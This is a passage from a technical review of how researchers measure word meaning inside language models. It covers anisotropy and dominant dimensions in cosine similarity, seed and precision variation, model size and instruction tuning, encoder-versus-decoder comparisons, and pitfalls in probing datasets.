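Zhao and colleagues' results show that the distinction between shared meaning and sense in context can't be the full explanation. They predicted broad semantic classes, such as "food" or "organization", from BERT vectors. For individual occurrences of a word, scores rose through the layers and levelled off near the top, as in the work on senses. But when they averaged all of a word's occurrences, which should favour its shared meaning, layer 10 still scored best.

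| Study | What it tests | How it compares vectors | Best layers in the 12-layer BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethayarajh | shared meaning | cosine | 1 and 2, on SimLex |
| Bommasani and colleagues | shared meaning | cosine | 1 with few sentences; 1 to 4 with many |
| Zhao and colleagues | shared meaning | neural network probe | 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues | class in context | neural network probe | near the top |
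| Coenen and colleagues | sense in context | nearest average | the top |

The classes in the third row are broader than similarity ratings, which may explain some of the contrast. A probe can also learn to ignore dimensions that don't help, while the cosine uses every dimension as it stands. Similarly, when Coenen and colleagues trained a linear transformation to bring uses of the same word sense together, the last layer's score rose only slightly, to 71.5, but the scores of earlier layers rose much more. So a layer may score low on a fixed distance measure only because the measure captures that layer's information poorly.

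The scores also differ between these studies. On SimLex, Ethayarajh's best BERT score was 0.320, while Bommasani and colleagues reached 0.513 with the same size of model. Averaging may not explain this gap, because GloVe's scores also differ, at 0.194 in one study and 0.371 in the other, and GloVe has no layers or contexts to choose from. Li and colleagues, who tested only nouns, report 0.437 for GloVe. These differences may come from the choice of word pairs, the treatment of missing words or the version of GloVe. Layers can therefore be compared only within each study.

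Current decoders don't fully follow BERT's pattern. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) summarises work by Liu and colleagues on Llama 2, in which scores on the Word-in-Context task peaked around layers 6 to 8 of 32, within the first quarter of the network, even though the task tests meaning in context. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe's accuracy at recovering the exact word goes up and down across the layers of large models. If word identity steadily gave way to sentence meaning, that accuracy should only fall.

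### How one dimension can decide a cosine

If word vectors were spread evenly in all directions, the average cosine between random words would be about 0. Ethayarajh found that the vectors of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 instead occupy a narrow cone in almost every layer, a property called anisotropy. In GPT-2, the average cosine between random words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. If random pairs average 0.99, a cosine of 0.95 between two uses of "bank" suggests that the uses are less similar than two random words typically are, although 0.95 would normally suggest that they are very similar. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts each layer's average for random words from that layer's scores.

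The crowding can come from a single dimension. Take the vectors u = (1, 0, 50) and v = (0, 1, 50). Their cosine is

(1 × 0 + 0 × 1 + 50 × 50) / (√2501 × √2501) = 2500 / 2501 = 0.9996

Without the third dimension, the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their cosine is 0. The two words' vectors share only a large value in the third dimension, which every other word's vector might have too.

A large number that is the same for all words does limited harm. It pushes every cosine towards 1, but if the remaining parts of the vectors have similar lengths, the order of the pairs stays the same, and so does the Spearman correlation. A large dimension does more harm when it varies for reasons unrelated to meaning. For example, a third vector, w = (1, 0, 5), matches u on the first two dimensions and differs on the third.

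| Pair | Cosine, all dimensions | Cosine, first two dimensions | Cosine after standardising |
|---|---|---|---|
| u and v | 0.9996 | 0 | −0.58 |
| u and w | 0.984 | 1 | 0 |

With all three dimensions, u looks closer to v than to w, although it agrees with w on everything but the dominant dimension. Standardising is a common remedy. For each dimension, the researcher subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so that no dimension dominates because of its scale:

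z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Applying this to the three vectors puts the pairs back in the right order, as the last column shows. A real study would calculate the means and standard deviations from thousands of tokens.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found in *All Bark and No Bite* that this happens in practice. They split the cosine into each dimension's contribution and measured how much of the average similarity between random words came from the dimension that contributed most. They then removed that dimension and checked how well the new cosines predicted the old ones.

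| Model and layer | Average cosine of random words | Share from the largest dimension | Variance in the old cosines that the new ones explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 5% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 82% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 12% |
| GloVe (static) | 0.104 | 11% | 99% |

In BERT's layer 11, one of 768 dimensions largely determines which pairs of words look similar. GPT-2 depends less on its largest single dimension, but removing the top three reduces the explained variance to 23%. The problem is minor in earlier layers and static vectors.

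These dominant dimensions mostly respond to full stops and to the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens in first position have an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for tokens elsewhere. When a researcher feeds GPT-2 a word on its own, with no other token before it, the word is in first position, so nearly all such words will have very similar vectors. This may be one reason words encoded alone do badly on similarity tests.

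### What standardising does to the scores

Timkey and van Schijndel compared cosines with human ratings on the same four datasets as Bommasani and colleagues, using 200 to 500 sentences per word. Standardising improved the correlation in every layer of all four models except some early layers of BERT. After standardising, cosines from the later layers correlated with the ratings at least as well as those from the middle layers.

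Timkey and van Schijndel's explanation for the lower cosine scores in the upper layers of earlier studies is that the information about word meaning is still there, but a few dimensions keep the cosine from measuring it. This also fits the probing results, in which a probe could find classes in BERT's layer 10 even though raw cosines had favoured the lowest layers.

Dominant dimensions distort the cosine, but that probably doesn't explain every decline in the higher layers. The relation task of Vulić and colleagues used a trained neural network instead of cosines, and its scores also levelled off or fell when they included higher layers in the average. Tikhomirova and Wulff used probes too, and still found the last layers worse. Some information may also become harder to extract near the output.

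Different ways of correcting the vectors give different scores. Subtracting only the mean helped in most models but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions vary too much. Removing the seven strongest directions left the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 with poor correlations. Replacing each value with its rank within the vector helped everywhere, though often less than standardising. *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) recommends standardising as an essential step. Two studies that "correct for anisotropy" may use different methods and calculate the means from different collections of texts.

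### Frequent words

Word frequency also affects cosines. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) compared cosines from BERT with human judgments and found that cosine understates how similar frequent words are to other words and to other uses of the same word. Frequent words tend to have more senses, but the effect remained after the team controlled for the number of senses.

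Word frequency distorted similarity scores before BERT, too. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) reports that static vectors of words with similar frequencies are closer together than their meanings justify. *Word Embedding for Social Sciences* (2022), a survey, describes a correction that discounts each vector's length according to the word's frequency before calculating similarity.

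Frequency can distort any score that compares cosines across common and rare words. For example, APD measures meaning change by how low the cosines are between a word's old and new uses, so if BERT's cosines are too low for frequent words, those words will seem to have changed more than they did. The same model can also score differently on two test sets because one contains more common words, even if people find the pairs in both equally hard to judge.

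### Dominant dimensions in current models

Later models still have dominant dimensions, but they don't always behave like those in GPT-2. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, examined the last layer of eight decoders with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo 2. In each model, between 4 and 38 of the several thousand dimensions had extreme values on at least half of 50,000 text fragments.

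Setting these few dimensions to zero often made the model's predictions worse. Llama's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 49.2% to 41.8%, and Qwen's from 49.9% to 32.2%. Removing the same number of random dimensions changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points. Most of the models predicted a wider range of tokens without the extreme dimensions, and a small set of very common ones, such as "the" and "a", when only those dimensions were kept. Macocco and colleagues conclude that the dimensions push the model towards frequent words, which are usually a sensible guess.

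Timkey and van Schijndel had found that the dimensions that dominate the cosine hardly affect the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet. The extreme dimensions do matter in most of the newer models, but OPT and Gemma are exceptions. The two teams also used different rules to choose their dimensions. Standardising may still be right for a study of word meaning, because a tendency to predict "the" next has little to do with what the preceding word means. But a researcher who wants to describe what the model uses can't dismiss these dimensions as noise.

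Models also differ in which layers have the most similar word vectors. In GPT-2, the similarity grows towards the output. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports that in Llama models the average cosine similarity between words jumps at the second layer and then falls. Correcting only the top layers would therefore miss the layers where the similarity is highest in Llama.

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested when the choice of similarity measure matters, using 19 measures, 19 models of up to seven billion parameters and seven datasets of sentence pairs. In ten of the models, the embeddings' variance was spread fairly evenly over the dimensions, and the best alternative to cosine similarity beat it by an average of only 0.001 in Spearman correlation. In the other nine, the best alternative beat it by 0.055. Comparing the ranks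 of the embedding values instead of the values themselves gave almost all of that gain. When Parupudi removed the dominant directions, cosine similarity performed better and the advantage nearly disappeared.

These results are for sentences, so the size of the gain may differ for words. They suggest a simple check: reporting how much of the total variance belongs to the largest dimension. Parupudi uses a threshold of 1%. That is about 8 times an even share in a model with 768 dimensions and about 41 times in one with 4,096, so the threshold is not equally strict for all models.

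Anisotropy can be measured in more than one way. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) uses both the average cosine between tokens and IsoScore, which measures how evenly the variance is spread over the dimensions. The two can disagree. If every vector has 50 in its third dimension, the average cosine will be close to 1, but a measure based on variance won't be affected because that dimension has no variance. This may explain why Parupudi, using variance, classes multilingual BERT as well spread, while the 2026 work on multilingual disambiguation, using average cosines among other measures, finds multilingual models more crowded than monolingual ones.

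For the same reason, a raw cosine value means little outside its own model and layer. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) cites a review warning that a threshold learned for one model may not transfer to another. A rule such as "two uses with a cosine above 0.8 have the same sense" would accept nearly every pair of uses in GPT-2's last layer.

### Numerical precision and batch size

Some differences between setups can usually be ignored. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, and researchers often use 16-bit formats instead of 32-bit ones to save memory. They also process texts in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. Two teams with the same model and text can therefore get slightly different vectors.

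Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how numerical precision and batch size affect probes for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. Khatri trained each probe on vectors extracted at one precision with a batch size of 4, then tested it on vectors extracted at other precisions and batch sizes. In 1,392 comparisons on the last token of the prompt, accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points, and only 0.076% of individual answers changed. When only the batch size varied and the model used 32-bit numbers, none of the 201,960 answers changed.

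In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size shifted the vectors themselves by about 1% of their length. That is too little to push most examples across a probe's decision boundary, but it can change which vectors are nearest to each other. About 5% of a vector's ten nearest neighbours differed between bfloat16 runs, so these shifts affect methods that depend on individual neighbours more than they affect probes. Gemma failed outright in the float16 format, where some values became too large to store and most of the vectors were unusable.

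Rounding matters more when the vectors come from text that the model writes. In bfloat16, two runs with different batch sizes had different tokens in 25% of cases by the twentieth token. The probe's answers changed in 12.9% of cases where the tokens differed and at most 0.15% where they matched. Khatri attributes the larger changes to the different text rather than the arithmetic, so a study that probes generated text can avoid most of them by saving the text from one run and reusing it in all the others.

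## Experiments that change the model

Two teams can extract and compare vectors in the same way and still not know why one model scores higher than another, because developers rarely change only one thing between models. BERT-Base is a 12-layer encoder that Google trained on books and Wikipedia. Pythia-410M is a 24-layer decoder trained on the Pile, a larger and more varied collection of English documents. They also use different tokenizers. If a probe for word senses scored five points higher on BERT-Base, the reason could be the reading direction, the training text, the tokenizer or the number of layers.

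Some studies avoid this by holding most of the model fixed.

| Design | Kept the same | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated training | architecture, size, training text | starting weights and order of the texts |
| Family of sizes | training text, recipe, tokenizer | number of parameters |
| Base and tuned version | everything up to the end of pretraining | later training |
| Matched encoder and decoder | size, training text, recipe | reading direction and prediction task |

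Even these designs don't isolate a factor perfectly. A larger model in the same family also has more layers and wider vectors, which can affect a probe's score, as described earlier.

### Training the same model again

A random seed is a number that fixes a model's starting weights and the order of its training texts. A published model usually comes from one seed, and another seed would have produced a somewhat different model.

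Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained BERT-Base 25 times with different random seeds to see how much the results would vary. In one experiment they froze each model and trained a small neural network on its vectors to decide which noun a pronoun refers to. Accuracy barely depended on the seed, at 62.6% plus or minus 1.2. They also measured gender bias, as the correlation between how the network treated 60 occupations and the shares of women and men who work in them. That correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7, so a team with a single copy of BERT could have reported almost no bias or a strong one.

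van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, did the same for decoders. They added 45 training runs to the Pythia family, nine for each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, which makes ten runs per size with the originals. They probed all of them on seven tasks, including coreference, names, semantic tags and sentiment. Their probe learns its own weighted mix of the layers, so the results don't depend on a choice of layer. Scores rose with model size, and they describe the representations as similar across seeds. The main text shows the spread of the probing scores as bands in a graph and gives no figures, so it doesn't supply a threshold that other studies could use.

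Two of the 50 runs, both of models with 410 million parameters, were outliers. Their training loss spiked, and their accuracy on question-answering tasks fell more than two standard deviations from the average for that size. Anyone who had downloaded only one of them would have underestimated what the architecture can do. Both models' weights began to deviate long before their scores dropped, but van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict the final performance reliably.

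Models with similar scores can also give different answers. When van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers of models trained with different random seeds to the same multiple-choice questions, Cohen's kappa was only about 0.5. A finding that a model handles "bank" but not "star" may therefore not hold for a new seed, even if the overall accuracy stays similar.

Findings about where a model does something can also vary with the training seed. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how Pythia models tell apart the senses of nouns in phrases like "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They looked for the attention head (a component that passes information between tokens) that linked the noun most strongly to the word before it. In nine versions of the smallest model, trained with different seeds, performance improved at about the same point in training, but the strongest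 head was in layer 3 in roughly half of them and in layer 4 in the rest.

Seeds probably matter more for tests of meaning than for tests of grammar. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far two runs, p and q, differ in their predictions of the next token w:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(w) log(p(w) / q(w))

The sum covers every token in the vocabulary and is zero when the runs' predictions are identical. By the end of training, runs agreed well on frequent words and on function words such as "the". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and for rare words they differed more than before training began. Runs of larger models returned to agreement faster. These are differences in output, so they don't prove that the hidden states of content words vary as much, but semantic datasets consist mostly of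 content words.

### How large a gap has to be

Suppose that changing the seed moves a model's score with a standard deviation of s. If a study compares two kinds of model and has one run of each, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of s√2. To exceed seed variation at the usual 5% level, the gap must be at least

1.96 × √2 × s ≈ 2.8s

With k runs of each kind, the threshold falls to about 2.8s / √k, or somewhat more when k is small.

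Some published figures allow a rough estimate of s. Besides the two from the MultiBERTs, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that its baseline model's average BLiMP score varied by 1.6 points over three seeds.

| Score | Variation across seeds | Estimate of s | Gap needed between single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference accuracy, BERT | ±1.2 points | 1.2 | 3.3 points |
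| Gender bias correlation, BERT | 0.1 to 0.7 in 25 runs | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| BLiMP average | 1.6 points in 3 runs | 0.9 | 2.6 points |

The first row is based on reading "±1.2" as a standard deviation. In the other two, the standard deviation is estimated by dividing the observed range by the typical range, in standard deviations, of that many random draws, which is very rough with only three runs. Even so, an accuracy gap of less than about three points between two single models is weak evidence that one kind of model is better.

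The BLiMP study also tested whether training a model first on artificial strings of brackets helps it learn language. The effect on BLiMP was below the threshold, ranging from −0.3 to +0.9 points depending on the seed, so a single run could have supported either answer.

A gap between two models has to be larger on a narrow test than on an average of many tests to be good evidence of a real difference. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 training configurations, scoring learning from 0 to 1. The median difference between the best and worst seed was 0.020, but in a tenth of the cases it was 0.160 or more. When accuracy is well above chance, the study's formula is close to (accuracy − 50) / 50, so these differences correspond to about 1 and 8 percentage points of accuracy. A five-point gap could easily be due to the seed if it is on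 negation alone, but probably isn't if it is on an average of 34 phenomena.

The choice of test items also adds uncertainty. Sellam and colleagues propose the Multi-Bootstrap, which draws a random set of runs and a random set of test items, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference between the two kinds of model. It does this many times, and the p-value is the share of draws in which the difference has the wrong sign. They used it to compare two ways of reducing gender bias, with 25 runs of each. Resampling only the runs gave p = 0.005, and resampling only the 60 occupations gave p = 0.053. Resampling both gave p = 0.132, so even 25 runs per method did not make up for the short list of test words.

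When the design allows it, comparing tuned models with their own base versions can detect smaller effects than comparing unrelated models. Sellam and colleagues also trained each of the 25 original models further on text with swapped pronouns, then compared every model with its earlier version. The bias correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26 on average. Although the ranges of the two groups overlap, the paired difference was significant (p = 0.001).

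Papers sometimes report a standard deviation "over seeds" where only the probe's seed varies. Waldis and colleagues trained each probe in Holmes with five seeds and found an average deviation of 0.02. This measures how stable the probe is on one finished model and excludes variation from pretraining.

### Size within a family

Waldis and colleagues tested 59 models on Holmes's 208 datasets. They ranked the models by mean winning rate, the share of comparisons with the other models that a model wins. This lets them combine datasets with different metrics, but the winning rate doesn't show how large the margins are. A model that beat every other model by a tenth of a point on every dataset would have a winning rate of 100%.

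In the Pythia family, the winning rate rose from about 20% for the smallest models to about 60% for the largest. In T5, an encoder-decoder family, it rose from about 40% to 70%. Performance on morphology and syntax jumped once the models passed half a billion parameters (Pythia) or a billion (T5), while performance on semantics started higher and improved steadily.

Rivière and Trott got a different curve for word meaning in the same Pythia models. They tested how well cosine distances from each model's best layer explain human ratings of two uses of a noun. The distances explained 0.15 of the variation in ratings for the model with 14 million parameters, 0.524 for 410 million and 0.598 for 6.9 billion, compared with 0.64 for agreement between people. Most of the gain had therefore come by 410 million parameters. The largest model, with 12 billion, did slightly worse than the one with 6.9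 billion, but each of the large models is a single run.

The two curves may be compatible. Holmes covers many semantic tasks besides word sense, and as models grow, they can win more comparisons by ever smaller margins. The safe conclusion is that larger models do better on tests of meaning, at least up to a few hundred million parameters. Beyond that, how much size helps depends on the test and the measurement scale.

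### What later training does to a probe score

Holmes includes 11 instruction-tuned models along with their pretrained versions. On average, tuning raised the winning rate by 10% for morphology, 5% for syntax and 4% for reasoning, and lowered it by 1% for discourse and 3% for semantics. Waldis and colleagues conclude that tuned models get better at mimicking language than at understanding it.

The evidence for a loss in semantics is weak. The 11 changes range from −13% to +6%, and their mean of −3.3% is less than two standard errors below zero (the standard error is about 1.8). Six models got worse, three improved and two stayed the same. The results also aren't independent, since seven of the models started from Llama 2.

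| Tuned version of Llama 2 | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat | −6% | 0% | +3% |
| Tülu 2 | not tested | −13% | −9% |
| Orca 2 | not tested | −6% | not tested |
| Vicuna | not tested | 0% | not tested |

How a model is tuned seems to matter more than whether it is tuned. Four versions of the same 13-billion-parameter model differ by up to 13%. Waldis and colleagues suggest that the quality of the instructions matters, because Vicuna's developers used about 125,000 good ones and Tülu's used about 330,000 of lower quality. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on two models whose tuning also differed in other ways.

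Other comparisons of base and tuned models also find changes in both directions. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports probe accuracy on a syntax task for three small models. After instruction tuning, accuracy fell from 0.924 to 0.847 in Qwen3-0.6B and from 0.826 to 0.625 in Llama-3.2-1B, but rose from 0.569 to 0.660 in Gemma-4 E4B. The accuracies for individual seeds are all multiples of 1/48, which suggests a test set of 48 items. If so, the changes in Qwen and Gemma are about four items each, and only Llama's drop of about ten items looks substantial.

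When developers fine-tune a model on a single task, the effect on a probe probably depends on whether the task requires the probed property. Pavlick's review, discussed earlier, found less linguistic information in the top layers after fine-tuning. *Semantic Prosody in Machine Translation* (2025) instead probed for whether an English passive should stay passive in Chinese, which its models needed for their task. Fine-tuning raised the probe's accuracy in two translation models, mainly in the decoder layers. In a third, the encoder hardly changed, while layers 3 and 4 of the decoder lost information and the last layer gained some. Two teams that each probed only one layer of that decoder, layer 3 or the last, would therefore report opposite effects of fine-tuning.

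Tuning can also change a model's string probabilities without changing what a probe finds, so results from one method don't settle the other.

### Do decoders really lag behind encoders?

Waldis and colleagues compared architectures using the five encoders and six decoders with up to 220 million parameters. The encoders had a winning rate of 52% and the decoders 21%. The gap was clearest in morphology and syntax. They also looked at the most common words, such as "the", in three part-of-speech datasets. BERT and RoBERTa did better and more consistently on these words than GPT-2, and even Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters didn't match them.

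All the Holmes probes use the last layer, a limitation that Waldis and colleagues acknowledge. This probably hurts decoders more. BERT is trained to recover the word at a given position, so its last layer still has to describe that word, whereas a decoder's last layer has to predict the next one. At "bank", the decoder's last layer may hold more information about what could follow "bank" than about "bank" itself.

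Later work mostly supports this. Besides the layer results from Tikhomirova and Wulff described earlier, *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* reports that a linear probe gets worse at identifying the current token near the final layers. According to *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, later layers are typically more informative about word meaning in encoders, but not in Llama 2. One exception is Pythia-410M, whose last layer was the best of its 24 in Rivière and Trott's study.

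Using the last layer could account for the decoders' whole lag even if it lowers their scores only modestly, because a small drop in scores can cause a large drop in win rate. Suppose a decoder is on average as good as its opponents, and the gap between them varies from dataset to dataset with a standard deviation of 5 points. It would win half the comparisons. If using the last layer lowered all its scores by 4 points, it would win only 21%. The 5 and the 4 are invented, and nobody seems to have rerun Holmes on the decoders' middle layers, so the choice of layer could explain anything from a small part of the lag to nearly all of it.

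Waldis and colleagues prefer another explanation, that a decoder can't see later words. This must matter in "She broke the promise" and "She broke the glass", where the decoder computes the same vector for "broke". For this reason, Rivière and Trott used only the nouns in their dataset, where the clue to the meaning comes before the word, and left out the verbs, where it comes after. But missing context is a poor explanation for errors on "the", whose part of speech hardly depends on the rest of the sentence. Those errors seem better explained by the last layer having shifted to predicting the next word.

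A third possible cause is averaging. For tasks about whole sentences, Holmes averages the vectors of all the tokens. In a decoder, the vectors of tokens before a grammatical error can't reflect it, so they dilute the average. *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that when Gemma 2 reads in one direction, using the last token's vector works significantly better than the alternatives. It also found that letting the model read in both directions during fine-tuning raises its average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Both results come from fine-tuned models, so the effects on a frozen model may differ.

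Some of the decoders' lag may remain after all these corrections. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) introduces pairs of encoders and decoders with the same training data, architecture and recipe. On MNLI, a test of entailment, an encoder with 400 million parameters beat a decoder with a billion, even after the decoder had received further training on the encoder's task. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) reports that 50 billion tokens of such training didn't close the gap. But *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) found that models trained to predict the next word do better on some text representation tasks, and that training on the two tasks one after the other beats training on the encoder's task alone. So training to predict the next word doesn't by itself seem to produce poor representations.

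Researchers could use the matched pairs for a more decisive experiment by training the same probes on every layer of an encoder and its partner, then comparing the results.

| Comparison | Cause it tests |
|---|---|
| Last layer against the best layer, chosen on separate data | the last layer |
| Words with the clue before them against words with the clue after | missing later words |
| Average of all tokens against the last token | averaging |

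If the decoder caught up once the probe used its best layer, the choice of layer would explain most of the Holmes result. If it caught up on "marinated lamb" but not on "broke the promise", the gap would come from the later words that the decoder lacks. Cutting each sentence off after the target word would test this further, because the encoder would then have no later words either. The experiment would need several seeds per model, or a remaining gap well above three points.

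### One language or many

A comparison between a monolingual and a multilingual model usually also changes the tokenizer, the amount of text per language and the model size. *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, by Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, compared Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to Goldfish, a set of models each trained on one language. The paper gives the size of the Goldfish models as 125 million parameters in one place and 500 million in another, both far smaller than Llama. The test was subject-verb agreement, scored by string probability. Goldfish models were significantly better in 39 of 70 languages and worse in 7. In English, where Llama has by far the most training text, Llama scored 99.4% and Goldfish 96.4%.

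Jumelet and colleagues leave open whether the reason is the amount and quality of the data or the need to fit many languages into one model. The tokenizer probably contributes, because models made more mistakes when the correct verb form was split into more pieces than the incorrect one, and a multilingual vocabulary has less room for each language's words. These results don't measure meaning directly, but the work on ambiguous words mentioned earlier has the same confound. A cleaner test would train both models with the same tokenizer and the same amount of text in the language under study.

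### Models that outsiders can't probe

Probing a model requires its hidden states, which companies that keep their models' weights private generally don't provide. Their customers send text and receive text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few tokens. Some also sell text embeddings, but these are typically one vector per text from a separate model, not the chatbot's hidden states. Staff at these companies can probe their own models, but outsiders can't repeat the measurement or change the setup.

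Waldis and colleagues used only models with open weights, and the experiments on seeds rely on even smaller models, so it is uncertain whether the results hold for closed frontier models. Van der Wal and colleagues found that probing scores change in almost the same way during training across models of different sizes, with an average correlation of 0.99. But the largest of those models has 410 million parameters, and two training curves can have the same shape and end at different levels. Other findings change with size. Rivière and Trott found attention heads in the 410-million-parameter Pythia that picked out the clue to a word's sense regardless of the clue's position in the sentence or part of speech, but found none in the 14-million-parameter model.

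Outsiders can still compare the outputs of open and closed models, but outputs are only a rough guide to representations. For open models in both Holmes and a leaderboard of prompted tasks, the rank correlation between the Holmes semantics results and the leaderboard was 0.55 to 0.58. A closed model that answers like a well-studied open one may represent word meanings differently.

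## Experiments that change the dataset

Two teams with the same model and measurement setup can reach different conclusions because they test on different items. The makers of a dataset decide where the sentences come from, how to label them and how many to include. Several studies have varied these decisions while keeping the models the same.

### Templates and natural sentences

Researchers can build gap-filling tests such as "A robin is a ___" by inserting many different words into one template, or by blanking out a word in sentences that people wrote for other purposes. *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing* (Shaier, Bennett and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches on 16 encoders, including BERT, RoBERTa and several models for biomedical text. Four of its ten English datasets use templates and six use natural sentences. Most items test factual knowledge,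 not word meaning, but researchers who test meaning face the same choice.

Two of the datasets, Google-RE and T-REx, exist both as templates and as natural sentences. The template for a singer's birth year is "Tan Jiexi (born ___)", while the natural version is a Wikipedia sentence that also gives the day, the city and the profession. The models rank all the answers in the dataset, and accuracy is the share of prompts for which the right answer ranks first. Average accuracy on Google-RE was 9.4% with the natural sentences and 2.5% with the templates. On T-REx it was 21% and 11%.

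The rankings changed too. Bioformer, a small biomedical model, came 7th on the Google-RE sentences and 15th on the templates, while BERT-large came first and BERT-base second on both. The lower ranks on the templates mean very little because those models got so few prompts right. Bioformer got about 6 of the 6,110 prompts right, as did the models in 14th and 16th place, and the model in 10th place got about 20.

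The effect of model size also differs between the two kinds of dataset. Larger models generally beat their smaller versions on natural sentences, but RoBERTa-base beat RoBERTa-large on the Google-RE templates.

Natural sentences contain more clues than templates do. For example, only a year fits after "born December 2,". Models also gave the same answers more often with templates, regardless of whom the prompt was about. Shaier and colleagues conclude that natural sentences are better for estimating how much a model knows. But the general-purpose models were all trained on Wikipedia, so some of their success on Wikipedia sentences may come from memorized wording.

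Changing the list of possible answers can change how models rank. When Shaier and colleagues expanded the list for one dataset from 303 answers to 8,827, average accuracy fell from 17% to 8.7%. The added wrong answers also reversed the order of two models, with RoBERTa-large dropping from 14% to zero and Bioformer from 12% to 6%.

Templates cause a different problem when researchers train a probe on them. Bhattacharya, Zouhar and Bojar (2022), in *Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes*, trained a classifier on weighted word counts, without a language model, and it was nearly perfect on most of BLiMP's semantic tasks. One BLiMP pair is "There was a rug disappearing" and "There was every rug disappearing", where a classifier can identify the unacceptable sentence from the word "every". They conclude that BLiMP is unsuitable for probing grammaticality. This objection doesn't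 apply directly to tests that compare string probabilities, because no classifier learns from the templates.

Bhattacharya and colleagues also probed BERT for whether a sentence is ambiguous. One layer reached 75%, but a baseline using word counts scored 9 points higher. For sentence complexity, BERT reached 86% and the baseline only 48%. But the complex sentences were much longer on average (about 25 words against 14), and the baseline evidently wasn't using length, since it scored at chance. A baseline can rule out only the shortcuts it is able to use, so BERT may still have relied on length.

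### When perplexity and accuracy rise together

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. Encoders don't predict a text from left to right, so Shaier and colleagues blanked out one token at a time and calculated a pseudo-perplexity:

PPL(X) = exp(−(1/t) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | all the other tokens))

Here t is the number of tokens. On natural sentences, accuracy fell as perplexity rose, as expected (correlation −0.60), but on templates it rose with perplexity (+0.83). Shaier and colleagues suggest that less certain models are less likely to repeat one answer for every prompt.

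The evidence for a change of sign is thin. The correlations compare averages for whole datasets, so one rests on six points and the other on four, and neither is significant (p = 0.20 and 0.16). These are the four points for templates:

| Template dataset | Average pseudo-perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical Wikidata | 24.7 | 1.1% |
| CTD (chemicals, genes and diseases) | 77.4 | 0.2% |
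| Google-RE | 295 | 2.5% |
| T-REx | 396 | 11% |

A simpler explanation is that perplexity covers every token in the prompt, while accuracy depends only on the answer. Take two invented four-token prompts. In the first, the model gives a rare surname a probability of 0.0001 and the other three tokens, including the right answer, 0.5 each, so the perplexity is 16.8. In the second, it gives three familiar words 0.5 each and the right answer 0.01, so the perplexity is 5.3. The model gives the right answer a higher probability in the first prompt, even though that prompt has the higher perplexity. The general templates are full of personal names that are hard to guess, whereas the biomedical ones may have predictable wording and obscure answers.

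Within a single dataset, models with lower perplexity are not always more accurate. On the T-REx templates, DistilBERT and the two sizes of BERT follow the usual pattern, with the three lowest perplexities and the three highest accuracies. On CTD, however, Bioformer has the second-highest accuracy with a perplexity of 76, while a much less accurate model has a perplexity of 11.

### Words shared by the training and test sets

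In edge probing, a probe gets the vectors for one or two stretches of text, such as "Google", and predicts a label, such as "organisation". Ray Choudhury and Kalra (*Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, 2023) checked 17 edge probing datasets for test items that also occur in the training set, always with the same label. A probe can label these items correctly by memorising the training set. Repeated items made up 87% and 71% of the test items in two datasets of names, 32% in a dataset of semantic roles, and 3% in a dataset of relations between nouns.

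Memory helps even when the model has random weights. Such a model has learned nothing about companies, but its vectors for "Google" still resemble each other, so the probe can learn that this vector means "organisation". Suppose a share m of the test items are repeats:

accuracy = m × (accuracy on repeats) + (1 − m) × (accuracy on new items)

In a hypothetical test with four equally common labels, 80% of the names also appear in the probe's training data, and the probe gets all of those right with either model. On new names, it gets 90% right with a pretrained model and 25%, which is chance, with a randomly initialized one. The overall scores are therefore 98% and 85%, a gap of 13 points, compared with 65 points on new names alone.

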